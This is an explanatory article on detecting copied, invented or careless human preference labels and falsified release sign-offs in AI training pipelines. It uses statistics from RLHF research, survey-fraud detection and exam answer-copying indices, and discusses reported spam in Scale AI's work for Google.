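# Detecting duplicated or fabricated human feedback labels and audit sign-offs in AI pipelines

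## What a label and a sign-off claim, and how each can be false

AI developers depend on recorded human judgment at two points. During training, people compare or rate a model's answers, usually for pay. Before release, other people review test results and approve the model, and outside auditors may also approve the company's controls. Detecting false records means finding out whether the recorded judgment or review took place as described.

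A label is one recorded human judgment on one item, such as which of two model answers is better. A sign-off is a named reviewer's recorded statement that someone carried out a check and that the reviewer accepts its result. Both are easy to falsify, because a database row or a name under a report looks the same whether or not anyone did the work. Journalists have described spam in work that the labelling company Scale AI did for Google, and critics allege that the compliance company Delve provided audit reports without any real review. A false label ends up in training, where it can teach a model something nobody wanted, and a false sign-off removes a check that might have caught the problem.

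### From a task to a reward model

The people who give labels rarely work for the company that uses them. Using only public sources, Silva counted at least 30 intermediary firms that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia (*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*). Three parties therefore appear in most label records: the annotator, the person named as giving the label; the vendor, which recruits annotators and delivers their labels; and the requester, which orders the labels and trains on them.

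One public dataset shows most of the path. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Nvidia took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and generated two answers to each with two different models. The record at this point is the task record, which contains an item number, the prompt, and the two answers as the annotator will see them.

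The annotator picks one of six grades, from "the first answer is much better" to "the second answer is much better", or rejects both, and writes a justification of one or two sentences. Nvidia allowed annotators to search the web but not to use language models. The label consists of the item number, annotator number, choice and justification. Labelling software usually also logs when the annotator opened the item and submitted a choice, and the vendor tends to keep those records.

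The vendor then checks the annotations. For an earlier dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), every annotation went through automated checks and at least two human reviews, and the vendor removed the work of annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who repeatedly disagreed with others. Each review entry is a small sign-off, and a reviewer can falsify it in the same ways a safety officer can falsify a larger one.

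The vendor then delivers a file and sends an invoice. Nvidia independently checked the quality of the data Scale AI sent for the original *HelpSteer* (2023), a step that should leave an acceptance record on the requester's side. At handover, the vendor and requester can each compute the file's hash, a short, fixed-length value calculated from the data. If the two hashes match, they hold the same file, and a later edit to either copy will change its hash.

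Wang and colleagues filtered and averaged their labels before training. They collected three to five labels per item, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the item if those three were still more than two points apart. For each remaining item, they averaged the three labels and rounded the result. The training record may therefore hold a grade that no single person gave, and an investigator who has only the averaged grades cannot trace them to individual annotators. Two copied labels are also likely to survive the filter because they agree perfectly, and the label it drops may be the honest one.

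Last comes the reward model, a model that learns from preference labels to score answers, and whose scores then steer the training of another model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe this step for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores stands for the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to the other:

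P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that annotators preferred tend to score higher, and a fabricated label affects the scores just as a genuine one does. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so a single invented ranking could add as many as 36 false comparisons to the data. The training log records this last step and should identify the version of the dataset used. Developers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

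### From an evaluation to a release

Fewer people handle a release approval. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

The path begins with evaluations, which test what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and their results are the first record. Reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards follow, which The Decoder described as the basis for approval decisions. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, which can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership decides, and its recorded decision is the sign-off in the narrow sense. Under OpenAI's *Frontier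 Governance Framework*, the company also documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might no longer hold. The last step is the release, and its date is the only record that outsiders can easily check.

OpenAI was rewriting the framework behind this procedure in August 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to outside release, so one model now gets several sign-offs. In it, OpenAI writes only that the advisory group "may" review these determinations, so a missing recommendation from the group doesn't prove that anyone skipped a step.

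Labels and sign-offs also differ in their custodians, the parties that hold a record and can change it. Labels have at least two custodians, since the vendor holds the session logs and the requester holds the training set, so each can compare its records with the other's. A developer that approves its own release is normally the custodian of nearly every record of that approval, and it also wants the model released.

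### Four claims, and how they fail

A requester who trains on a label accepts four claims: that a particular person made it, that they looked at the item being labeled, that they did so at the recorded time, and that they reached the recorded judgment. A board or customer that relies on a sign-off accepts the same four claims about a test report instead of the two answers. False records differ in which of these claims is untrue.

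| False record | Claim that fails | As a label | As a sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | Looked at this thing | One annotator's choices reappear under a second account | The last model's review reappears with a new name and date |
| Invented | All four | Someone generates rows to fill a quota | Someone writes minutes for a meeting that nobody held |
| Made by someone or something else | This person | A chatbot or a friend does the work on the annotator's account | A colleague or a script signs for the reviewer |
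| Backdated | At this time | Late labels carry dates from before the deadline | An approval written after the release carries an earlier date |
| Signed without review | Looked at this thing | The annotator clicks without reading | The reviewer approves an unread report |

A record is duplicated if someone copied it from another record and presents it as a separate judgment or review. A record is fabricated if the named person did not make the judgment or review it describes. A label copied into a second person's account is both.

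The claim about the judgment can also become false later, even if the other claims remain true. For example, a reviewer asks for more testing, and a week later someone changes the entry to "approved". Tamper-evident records let someone other than the custodian detect such a change or a deletion. They help much less when an annotator labels answers without reading them, because that record was false from the start and nobody has altered it.

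Server logs can help check the claimed time, and login and payment records can help check who did the work. Neither the labeling process nor the sign-off process records attention directly. A reviewer who opens a report, waits ten minutes and signs leaves much the same traces as one who read it, so an unread sign-off is probably the hardest of the five to prove.

### Honest records that look false

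Repetition is the most common false alarm. If a connection drops just after a server has saved a label, the annotator's browser may send it again, and the database ends up with two identical rows a few seconds apart. Other repetitions are deliberate, so an investigator needs the collection plan before counting duplicates. Nvidia paid for three to five labels on every item, so its data should contain the same item number with different annotators. The same person can also legitimately label the same item twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether users like answers that draw on their personal history, ten participants came back after three days to judge 75 pairs a second time. A search for repeated combinations of person and item would flag all 75. InstructGPT's rankings would look odd too, with up to 36 comparisons from one person in one sitting.

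Shared wording can also have ordinary explanations. Companies give reviewers a form to fill in, and two sound reviews on the same form will share most of their sentences. The useful check is whether the parts that ought to differ (the test results, the open problems, the model's name) do differ. People also give wrong labels honestly, by pressing the wrong button or misreading a prompt.

Weak opinions are harder to tell from fraud. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 44 cases from PRISM, a public dataset of scores from 1 to 100, where one person had scored the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people who have no opinion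 but must enter something. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to failures of the task such as misreading, and one to a real but unsettled view.

That sorting deserves some caution because it rests on the researchers' reading of the content. They count the scores for a greeting as non-attitudes partly because the greeting is bland, and some PRISM annotators may simply have clicked through. Their second dataset, PluriHarms, is better evidence against inattention because it excluded people who had failed attention checks. One of the remaining annotators still rated two equivalent requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and at 0 for harm. Treating such people as cheats would affect training. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, average harm ratings rose and the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of prompts.

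*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports repeated judgments from ten people, which give a rough idea of how consistent honest annotators are. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%), and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference was slight. The sample is very small, but an annotator's failure to repeat last week's choice clearly doesn't prove that the original label was fabricated.

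### How often honest annotators agree

People who label inconsistently will also disagree with each other. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It needs a baseline because someone who picks at random between two answers will still agree with a careful annotator half the time, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) points out. The paper reports rates from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the best annotators on the easiest.

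The most often quoted agreement rate comes from Ouyang and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test and whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. *GDPval* (2025) reported a similar rate, 71%, among professionals who compared work from their own occupations and spent more than an hour on each comparison. *TaP* (2025) gives 60% to 75% as the common range in earlier work, though its own annotators agreed close to 80% of the time.

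Some papers report Cohen's kappa instead, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 72.6% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is about 0.45. Wang and colleagues report 0.89 for their dataset, but the two numbers are not comparable, because theirs is a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they credit part of the result to filtering out outlying labels first. An agreement figure is of little use to an investigator who doesn't know whether it was computed before or after filtering.

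Disagreement between honest annotators makes it harder for a vendor to police their work. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported that Scale AI's quality control was complicated by disagreement among people who understood the task and tried to be consistent. If two honest annotators agree 73% of the time, they conflict on more than one item in four.

### Why most flags can be wrong

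Any test for fake labels will miss some and wrongly flag some genuine ones. How far to trust a flag depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all labels that are fake. Suppose, as an invented example, that a test catches 90% of fake labels and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones, and a requester runs it on 10,000 labels, of which 2% are fake.

The test catches 180 of the 200 fakes, but it also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine labels. Of the 670 flags, 490 are therefore wrong, or roughly three in four. Workers can lose pay over these errors because, as Silva notes, crowdwork platforms pay them per task and only if the client approves the work.

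The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the test separately from the base rate. It is the probability of a finding if the record is false divided by its probability if the record is genuine, here 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. If 2% of the labels are fake, the starting odds are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%. If 20% were fake, the same flag would raise the probability to about 82%. In practice nobody knows the base rate precisely, so an investigator does better to try several values than to pick one.

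A second test with the same ratio would raise the odds from 18:49 to 324:49, a probability of about 87%. This holds only if the tests err independently on genuine labels. If both tests flag fast work, they will both flag an honest annotator who works quickly, and the second flag will add almost no evidence.

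## Copied labels: repeated records and agreement too high to be chance

An investigator can look for copied labels using only the delivered file, because a copy resembles its original. Copying is easier to detect when each label contains more information. If two annotators submit the same long justification, they almost certainly didn't write it separately. A shared preference for answer B may well be honest, so only a long run of such matches is evidence of copying.

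### Exact duplicates

The search starts with a comparison key, the set of fields that must be equal for two rows to count as duplicates. The choice of key determines which duplicates the search finds.

| Key | What a match can reveal | Common honest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Item, annotator, choice | The same label saved or billed twice | A browser that sent the label again |
| Item, annotator | One person judging an item twice | A planned repeat to measure consistency |
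| Item, choice | Almost nothing | Ordinary agreement |
| Item, justification | One annotator pasting another's words | Very short texts such as "B is better" |
| Justification only | One text pasted across many items | Stock phrases from the instructions |

The choice of key matters for a dataset like Nvidia's preference dataset, which was planned to have three to five labels per item. A key that combines item and label would flag every item on which two annotators agreed, including a lot of honest work. Adding the annotator number to the key removes those flags, but the check then also misses labels that someone copied into a second account. It makes sense to run several keys.

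Item numbers are a weak part of any key for finding duplicates, because a vendor that resells old labels can renumber the items. A hash of the prompt and the two answers is safer. The software should sort the two answers before hashing and store the choice as the preferred text, not as "first" or "second". Otherwise a copier can hide a duplicate by swapping the answers and reversing the choice.

Text needs similar preparation, since a single changed character gives a different hash. Normalising usually means converting to lower case, collapsing repeated spaces, dropping punctuation and storing accented letters in one standard form. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, normalised lists of book authors from online bookstores, some of which copy from others. They kept author order and first and last names but ignored middle names. Normalising can also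 go too far. If the software drops single letters, "A is more accurate" and "B is more accurate" become the same sentence, and two annotators who disagreed look like copies.

Ek, Nystrom and colleagues point out in *A Variation on the Hit-Miss Model* that computer scientists also call this kind of matching record linkage or entity resolution. Some of that research deals only with exact duplicates, and some with free text containing typing errors. Copied text with a few words deliberately changed presents much the same problem as text with typing errors.

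### Reworded justifications

The standard way to find near-copies is to cut each text into overlapping pieces called shingles. A three-word shingle is any three consecutive words, so "the second answer is wrong" contains "the second answer", "second answer is" and "answer is wrong". The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share divided by the number that occur in either. Identical texts score 1 and texts that share no shingles score 0.

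Comparing every pair of documents takes too long in a large collection. Leskovec (2025) calculates in *CS246*, a Stanford course on very large datasets, that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million pairs a second. Ten million documents would take more than a year.

MinHash reduces the work by replacing each text with a short list of numbers. If all the shingles in the dataset are put into a random order, the probability that two texts have the same earliest shingle equals their Jaccard similarity. This is because each shingle that occurs in either text is equally likely to come first, and the two texts have the same earliest shingle only if the one that comes first occurs in both. In practice, a hash function supplies the random order, and 100 different hash functions give each text a signature of 100 numbers. The share of positions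 at which two signatures match estimates the similarity of the texts.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons between signatures. The software cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts texts with an identical band into the same bucket. It compares only texts that share a bucket at least once. If two texts have similarity s, they agree on a whole band with probability s^r and differ somewhere in it with probability 1 − s^r. They differ in all b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so the chance that the software compares them is

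P(compared) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Leskovec works this out for 20 bands of five numbers. At a similarity of 0.8, a pair has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 0.328, of agreeing on any one band, and a chance of about 0.9996 of sharing at least one bucket. At a similarity of 0.3, the chance of sharing a bucket is only about 0.05, and a direct comparison then removes most of the unwanted pairs. The chance rises gradually between these two similarities, reaching 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.975 at 0.7. Ten bands of ten numbers would produce fewer unwanted pairs but find only about 68% of the pairs at 0.8.

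These settings suit long documents better than annotators' justifications, which are often a sentence or two. A 20-word justification has 18 three-word shingles if none repeats. Changing one word in the middle replaces three of them, so the two versions share 15 of 21 distinct shingles, a similarity of 0.71. The 20-band search finds such a pair about 98% of the time. Changing another word elsewhere in the sentence lowers the similarity to 0.5 and the chance of detection to 47%. Two-word shingles would raise that chance to about 92%, but would also produce more matches between honest texts. For short texts, I expect shingle length to matter at least as much as the number of bands.

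Someone still has to read the justifications behind a high score, because honest annotators can write similar ones. Two annotators who judge the same item will both quote the prompt and name the same fault, and annotators who use the same language model can produce similar sentences without copying. A justification that reappears on a different item and mentions a detail found only in the original item is much harder to explain without copying.

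### Two annotators who agree too often

Many label records contain no text, only a choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that two annotators have both judged 200 items with two possible choices each, and that honest annotators on the project agree 73% of the time, close to the rate for InstructGPT. If the items are independent, the number of matches has

mean = 200 × 0.73 = 146

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.73 × 0.27) ≈ 6.3

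The two annotators match on 190 items, 44 (seven standard deviations) more than expected. By the binomial formula, the chance of 190 or more matches is about 6 × 10^−16.

That figure applies to a pair the investigator had already picked out. Searching a whole workforce involves far more pairs, since 1,000 annotators form 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500. A test that wrongly flags one honest pair in 1,000 would flag about 500 of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false flag below 5%, the threshold for each pair must be 0.05 / 499,500, or about one in ten million. In this example, a pair needs at least 177 matches out of 200 to be flagged, and the pair with 190 is still far above that.

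The correction lets partial copiers through. An annotator who copies half of the 200 labels and judges the rest honestly will match the source on about 173. That is below the threshold of 177, so the test would miss such a copier roughly four times in five.

Small overlaps are a bigger obstacle. Nvidia's 6,400 annotators gave only about 20 to 30 labels each on average, so most pairs can have shared few items. Two honest annotators who share 20 items have about a 1 in 540 chance of agreeing on all of them. Among 499,500 such pairs, more than 900 would match perfectly by chance. To use this test, a requester has to plan ahead and give many annotators the same large set of items.

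Easy items can make the calculation badly wrong. If the 200 shared items came from an easy batch on which honest annotators agree 95% of the time, the expected number of matches is 190, and the suspicious pair is ordinary. A smaller error in the assumed agreement rate also matters. At 85% agreement, the highest rate that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports, the chance of at least 190 matches is about seven in a million, so three or four of 499,500 honest pairs would reach that number.

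The false alarms come from applying the whole project's average to a pair whose items or opinions are more uniform than the project's. A mixture of easy and hard items doesn't cause them by itself. If the average for the shared items is right, the mixture makes the number of matches vary slightly less.

### The 85% rule for faked interviews

Survey researchers argued publicly about this problem. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) looked for interviews that someone had copied from genuine ones, with a few answers changed, to fill a quota. Their software, which Kuriakose describes in *PERCENTMATCH*, compares each respondent with every other and records each respondent's highest share of identical answers. They proposed that a survey was probably falsified in part if more than 5% of respondents matched someone else on more than 85% of the questions.

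*Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (Simmons, Mercer and colleagues, 2016) describes how the two researchers arrived at 85%. They generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents who answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random. Two such respondents match on half the questions on average, but a respondent's closest match among the 999 others averaged 66%. The closest match never exceeded 85%, even when the researchers let answers to different questions depend on each other. They then checked two long-running American studies and found only 35 respondents above 85%, less than 0.05% of the total.

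According to *can you trust international surveys* (2016), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Kuriakose and Robbins then applied the rule to 1,008 national surveys, which were collected over 35 years and contained more than 1.2 million observations. Nearly one in five surveys exceeded the limit.

Simmons and colleagues at the Pew Research Center replied that honest surveys can exceed the 85% threshold too. They first found a mistake in the theory. Kuriakose and Robbins had argued that close matches should be rare because two people with a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all 100 less than 1% of the time. But the same two people will agree on at least 85 questions more than 99% of the time.

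In the original simulation, every question split the respondents evenly. Simmons and colleagues then repeated it with the split varying at random, as it does in real surveys. Although no answers were copied, the typical artificial survey of 1,000 people had 15% of respondents above the line with 60 questions, and 91% with 20 questions. Samples of questions from one of the American studies gave similar results when the questions offered only two to four answers, with 25% of respondents above the line for 80 questions and 87% for 20.

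Their best evidence comes from real interviews. Pew conducted four American political surveys by telephone, with supervisors listening in, and between 12% and 39% of respondents were above the threshold. In a large survey on religion, no more than 6% of people in any random sample of about 1,000 were above it, but the rate was 39% among Mormons, 33% among atheists and 31% among Southern Baptists. It was 1% among Jews. People who share a religion often give the same answers to questions about it.

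Robbins answered in *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (Good Authority, 2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that a flag was only a reason to investigate. He accepted that the flag on Pew's religion survey was a false alarm. He also said the method had helped the Arab Barometer, which he directs, find a small group of fabricated interviews in one country, and had helped another project discover that it had published the wrong data file.

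Pew had a stake in the outcome because its own surveys were among those examined, but its numbers still make a fixed 85% rule very hard to defend. They don't clear the surveys that Kuriakose and Robbins flagged, since one honest survey exceeding the limit is no evidence about whether another is honest. Neither side knew how many of the flagged surveys contained copied interviews, so the one-in-five figure is only the share of surveys flagged and can't be used as a fraud rate.

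Labels often have the features that caused trouble here: few possible answers, short batches and lopsided results. If 95% of messages in a moderation task are harmless, two honest annotators will agree on nearly all of them. The statistic is more useful for comparing groups that did the same work. Pew compared the three companies that conducted its religion survey and found that 4% to 7% of respondents at each were above the threshold. If one of three labelling teams had 30% above it on the same kinds of items, the difference would need explaining.

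### Setting the expected agreement for each item

Educational testing offers a more careful method, because examiners have long needed to tell copying from similar knowledge. An answer-copying index compares the number of identical answers with the number expected for those two students on those particular questions. Romero, Riascos and Jara (2014), in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications*, give question i its own match probability π_i. The number of matches then has

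mean = Σ π_i

variance = Σ π_i(1 − π_i)

The π_i come from a model of how likely each student is to choose each option. In the version called the omega index, that likelihood depends on the student's ability and on the question. An equivalent model for labels would have a difficulty for each item and a skill or taste for each annotator. Romero and colleagues also proved that if the probabilities are known, flagging pairs with a high count of matches is the most powerful test of its kind, whichever questions the student copied. In practice nobody knows the probabilities, so someone relying on a poor model can still accuse honest people.

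Their way of checking for this is easy to adapt. They took 100,000 pairs of students from Colombian school exams in 2009. The students in each pair had sat in different rooms and could not have copied from each other, so any flag was a false alarm. They set each index to flag one honest pair in 1,000. The worst index flagged up to 2.6 per 1,000, while their recommended version of the omega index flagged between about 0.5 and 1.1, depending on the exam. They then replaced some of one student's answers with the other's to measure how much copying each index could detect.

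A requester could do the same with annotators from two vendors, provided that nobody works for both and the vendors don't share labels. The false-alarm rate would then come from the requester's own items, including the easy ones, which seems a much sounder basis for a threshold than a figure taken from another project.

### Why shared mistakes are stronger evidence

A count treats every match alike, but matching wrong answers are usually more informative than matching right ones. Two good students will both give the right answer to an easy question, but they have less reason to choose the same wrong option. The K-index, which the American testing organisation ETS used, therefore uses only wrong answers, as Holland (1996) explains in *Assessing Unusual Agreement Between the Incorrect Answers of Two Examinees*.

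In an example from Assessment Systems' *Bellezza & Bellezza (1989): Error Similarity Analysis*, two students both got 20 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on 18 of them. If each question has three wrong options and students pick among them at random, the chance of 18 or more matches is about one in four million. The true chance is higher because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Lewis and Thayer (1998) point out in *The Power of the K-Index (or PMIR) to Detect Copying* that a student may copy from someone who made no mistakes, which this method would miss.

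Dong and colleagues turned the same idea into a formula for data sources. Let ε be the chance that a source is wrong about an item, n the number of possible wrong values, and c the chance that a copier copies any given value. Two independent sources are both right with probability (1 − ε)², and both give the same wrong value with probability ε²/n. If one copies from the other, these become (1 − ε)c + (1 − ε)²(1 − c) and εc + (ε²/n)(1 − c). Dividing the second pair by the first gives the likelihood ratios for copying:

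same right value: c/(1 − ε) + 1 − c

same wrong value: cn/ε + 1 − c

different values: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2 and c = 0.8, which Dong and colleagues used for the bookstores, the ratios are as follows.

| Possible wrong values | Both right | Same wrong value | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (their setting for author lists) | 1.2 | 400 | 0.2 |
| 5 (a six-point scale) | 1.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 (a choice between two answers) | 1.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |

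The ratios multiply across items. One shared wrong author list is as much evidence of copying as 33 shared right ones. With a choice between two answers, one shared mistake is only as much evidence as about eight shared correct labels, because two annotators who are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. (The original model assumes at least two wrong values, though the arithmetic also works for one.) Written justifications are more useful here because a sentence can be wrong in so many ways. If two annotators complain about the same error and the answer doesn't contain it, that is good evidence of copying.

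The formula requires knowing which values are wrong, but copied votes can distort the majority vote normally used to decide this. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the correct values and the copying together. In their small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third that is often wrong. A simple vote gives the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. In its first round, the algorithm also assigns an 87% probability of copying to two independent sources, because they agree on three employers. It then repeats the vote with less weight on likely copies, and those three employers are identified as correct. The probability of copying drops to 18% for the independent pair but stays at 97% or more for the copiers and their source.

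In the real bookstore data, 2,916 pairs of stores had at least ten books in common, and the algorithm flagged 508 of those pairs as likely to involve copying. Allowing for copying raised the share of correct author lists from 71% to 83% on 100 books that the researchers checked against the covers. This is good evidence that the method improves the data, but the researchers didn't confirm with the bookstores that any of the 508 pairs had copied.

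Copying is harder to detect in preference labels because often no answer is officially right, so an investigator has to use gold items or treat unusual choices as if they were mistakes. Some mistakes are also common. Half the annotators may prefer a fluent answer with a false date, so their agreement on it is little evidence of copying. Dong and colleagues allow for this in an extension that gives less weight to common wrong values.

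### Groups that copy together

Copying can involve many people at once, and the usual quality checks may miss it. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, had eight workers label each post and flagged anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. This is a reasonable way to find people who click at random, but someone who copied the majority would get an excellent score. Five workers who copied from one another would also pass, because their shared label would always be the majority.

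*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) tested such an attack by adding simulated workers to real datasets. The colluders all gave the same randomly chosen label on each task, and the researchers kept adding them until malicious workers supplied half of the labels. A reweighted vote was more robust than a simple majority, especially against the colluders. However, these colluders agreed every time, which makes them about the easiest kind to detect.

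Dong and colleagues also tested more careful falsifiers. Against 25 ordinary sources, 1,000 falsifiers who copied everything from one another could not get any false values accepted. When the falsifiers copied only half of their values and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to get false values accepted. Four were enough when they copied 80% of their values from a source that was otherwise perfectly accurate. The last two results suggest that a group that mixes copied labels with other work could do a lot of damage before a pairwise test detected it.

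Testing groups of annotators directly is difficult because the number of possible groups doubles with every annotator added. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) deals with the same problem among academic reviewers by first sorting them into clusters by research interests and institution, then testing each cluster for unusual scores. This relies on colluders having something in common that the organisers can see, and annotators who met in a private chat group might not.

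*CABAL* (2026), a simulation of reviewers who collude over which papers they will review, also notes that each family of detectors assumes a particular pattern of behaviour. One assumes that colluding pairs ask for each other's papers and show little interest in any others. Pairwise agreement tests similarly assume that copiers match their source on a large share of items.

Colombia's examiners acted on groups instead of individuals. If an index flagged more than 60% of the students in a room, everyone in that room had to retake the exam under closer supervision. For flagging groups this way, Romero and colleagues recommend a correction that is less strict than Bonferroni's and limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It ranks the m pairs by their probability of a chance match, smallest first. It then finds the last pair whose probability is no more than the chosen limit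 times the pair's rank divided by m, and flags that pair and all those before it. The guarantee assumes that honest pairs are independent of one another, which is doubtful when one annotator appears in hundreds of pairs.

Some annotators agree without copying, because they follow the same shortcut, such as always clicking the answer on the left. Labelling software can distinguish this from copying by shuffling the order of the answers for each annotator. Two people who always click left will then prefer the same answer only about half the time, while two people who copy each other's preferences will still agree. Shuffling doesn't help when the shortcut depends on the answers themselves, such as always choosing the longer one. Annotators who follow that rule will match on nearly every item without copying.

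## Careless or invented labels: test items, annotator models and working traces

Comparing annotators' answers can find copies, but it can miss someone who types nonsense or clicks at random, because their answers may not match anyone else's. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported, based on internal documents, that Scale AI had received a large amount of such work on a project it ran for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale called the project "Bulba Experts", after its name for Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini.

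The project was supposed to employ specialists, but Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises Inc.'s finding that contributors submitted gibberish, false information and reasoning written by a chatbot, all of which the documents class as spam. Many worked through Remotasks, which Scale AI's *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) describes as a platform supporting its annotation business. Queue managers, who reviewed and approved the work, were best placed to notice the spam. One told Inc. that Scale had once put 800 spammers into their team and that there weren't enough staff to track such people down. Supervisors were also advised to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT.

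Former contractors said that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught came back using a VPN, which hides where a connection comes from. The queue manager said nobody verified the degrees that clients required. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) quotes a former contributor from the Inc. article, who said the project had "no authentication at the beginning". Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to "detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers".

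Both accounts could be true, since Scale may have paid for spam and still removed it before delivery. Settling this would require comparing the list of removed labels with the files Google received. Scale's own records may also be unreliable. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports Business Insider's finding that the company managed client projects in public Google Docs, some of which outsiders could edit. A note in an editable file saying that a worker had cheated would be weak evidence unless the edit history showed who wrote it.

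In some memos and guidelines, Scale called for refusing or removing contributors from whole countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Country is a very poor test for spammers, because it excludes honest annotators and misses spammers elsewhere. It is better to check what each annotator did.

### Gold items

A gold item is a test item whose answer the requester already knows. It should look like ordinary work. Suppose each annotator receives 20 gold items with two possible answers and must get at least 16 right. An annotator who is right on 90% of such items will pass about 96% of the time, and someone who clicks at random will pass about 0.6% of the time. With only ten gold items and a pass mark of eight, the random clicker's chance of passing rises to about 5.5%.

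Gold items for preference labels have to be pairs in which one answer is plainly worse, such as a reply to a different question, because neither choice is wrong when two answers are close in quality. An annotator who skims will notice the off-topic reply, so they can pass these items and still guess on every pair that needs careful reading.

Gold items also stop working once annotators recognise them, which the usual way of distributing them makes fairly easy. In another invented example, 1,000 annotators each judge 200 ordinary items and 20 gold items from a pool of 50, and every ordinary item goes to five people. Two friends who compare notes will have, on average, about eight gold items in common (20 × 20 / 50) but fewer than one ordinary item (200 × 4 / 999), so almost any item they have both seen is gold. Five friends who combine their lists will know about 92% of the pool. Each can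 then answer the gold items carefully, click through everything else and score better than honest colleagues.

A requester can slow the leaking of gold answers by replacing gold items often and not telling annotators which ones they failed. It can also compare each annotator's results on old and new gold items. A large drop on the new ones suggests the old answers have leaked, though the new items may be harder.

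If the vendor supplied the gold items or knows which they are, its staff can invent labels to fill a quota and still give the gold items the right answers. The requester should therefore mix in some gold items of its own without telling the vendor. On those with two possible answers, invented labels will be right only about half the time.

### Repeated items and swapped answers

A repeated item needs no known answer, because the annotator's second label is compared with the first. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a different session if possible and otherwise with at least 20 items in between. For five annotators who each give 2,000 ratings at $0.50 a rating, they calculate that repeating 5% adds 500 ratings, or $250 on a budget of $5,000.

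They also advise at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, which seems low for a choice between two answers. Suppose honest annotators choose the same answer again 68% of the time, as the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did. If a requester gives everyone 20 repeats and flags anyone who matches their first choice ten times or fewer, the test will catch about 59% of random clickers and wrongly flag about 7% of honest annotators. With 100 repeats and a cutoff of 59 matches or fewer, it will catch about 97% and wrongly flag fewer than 4%. Each annotator in the costed example would get 100 repeats, but an annotator who gives only 20 or 30 labels in total can't be tested this way.

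When the software shows a pair again, it should swap the two answers. Otherwise, someone who always clicks left will look perfectly consistent.

| What the annotator does | Same preference when the order is unchanged | Same preference when the answers are swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each pair with care | Usually | Usually |
| Clicks at random | Half the time | Half the time |
| Always clicks left | Always | Never |
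| Always picks the longer answer | Always | Always |

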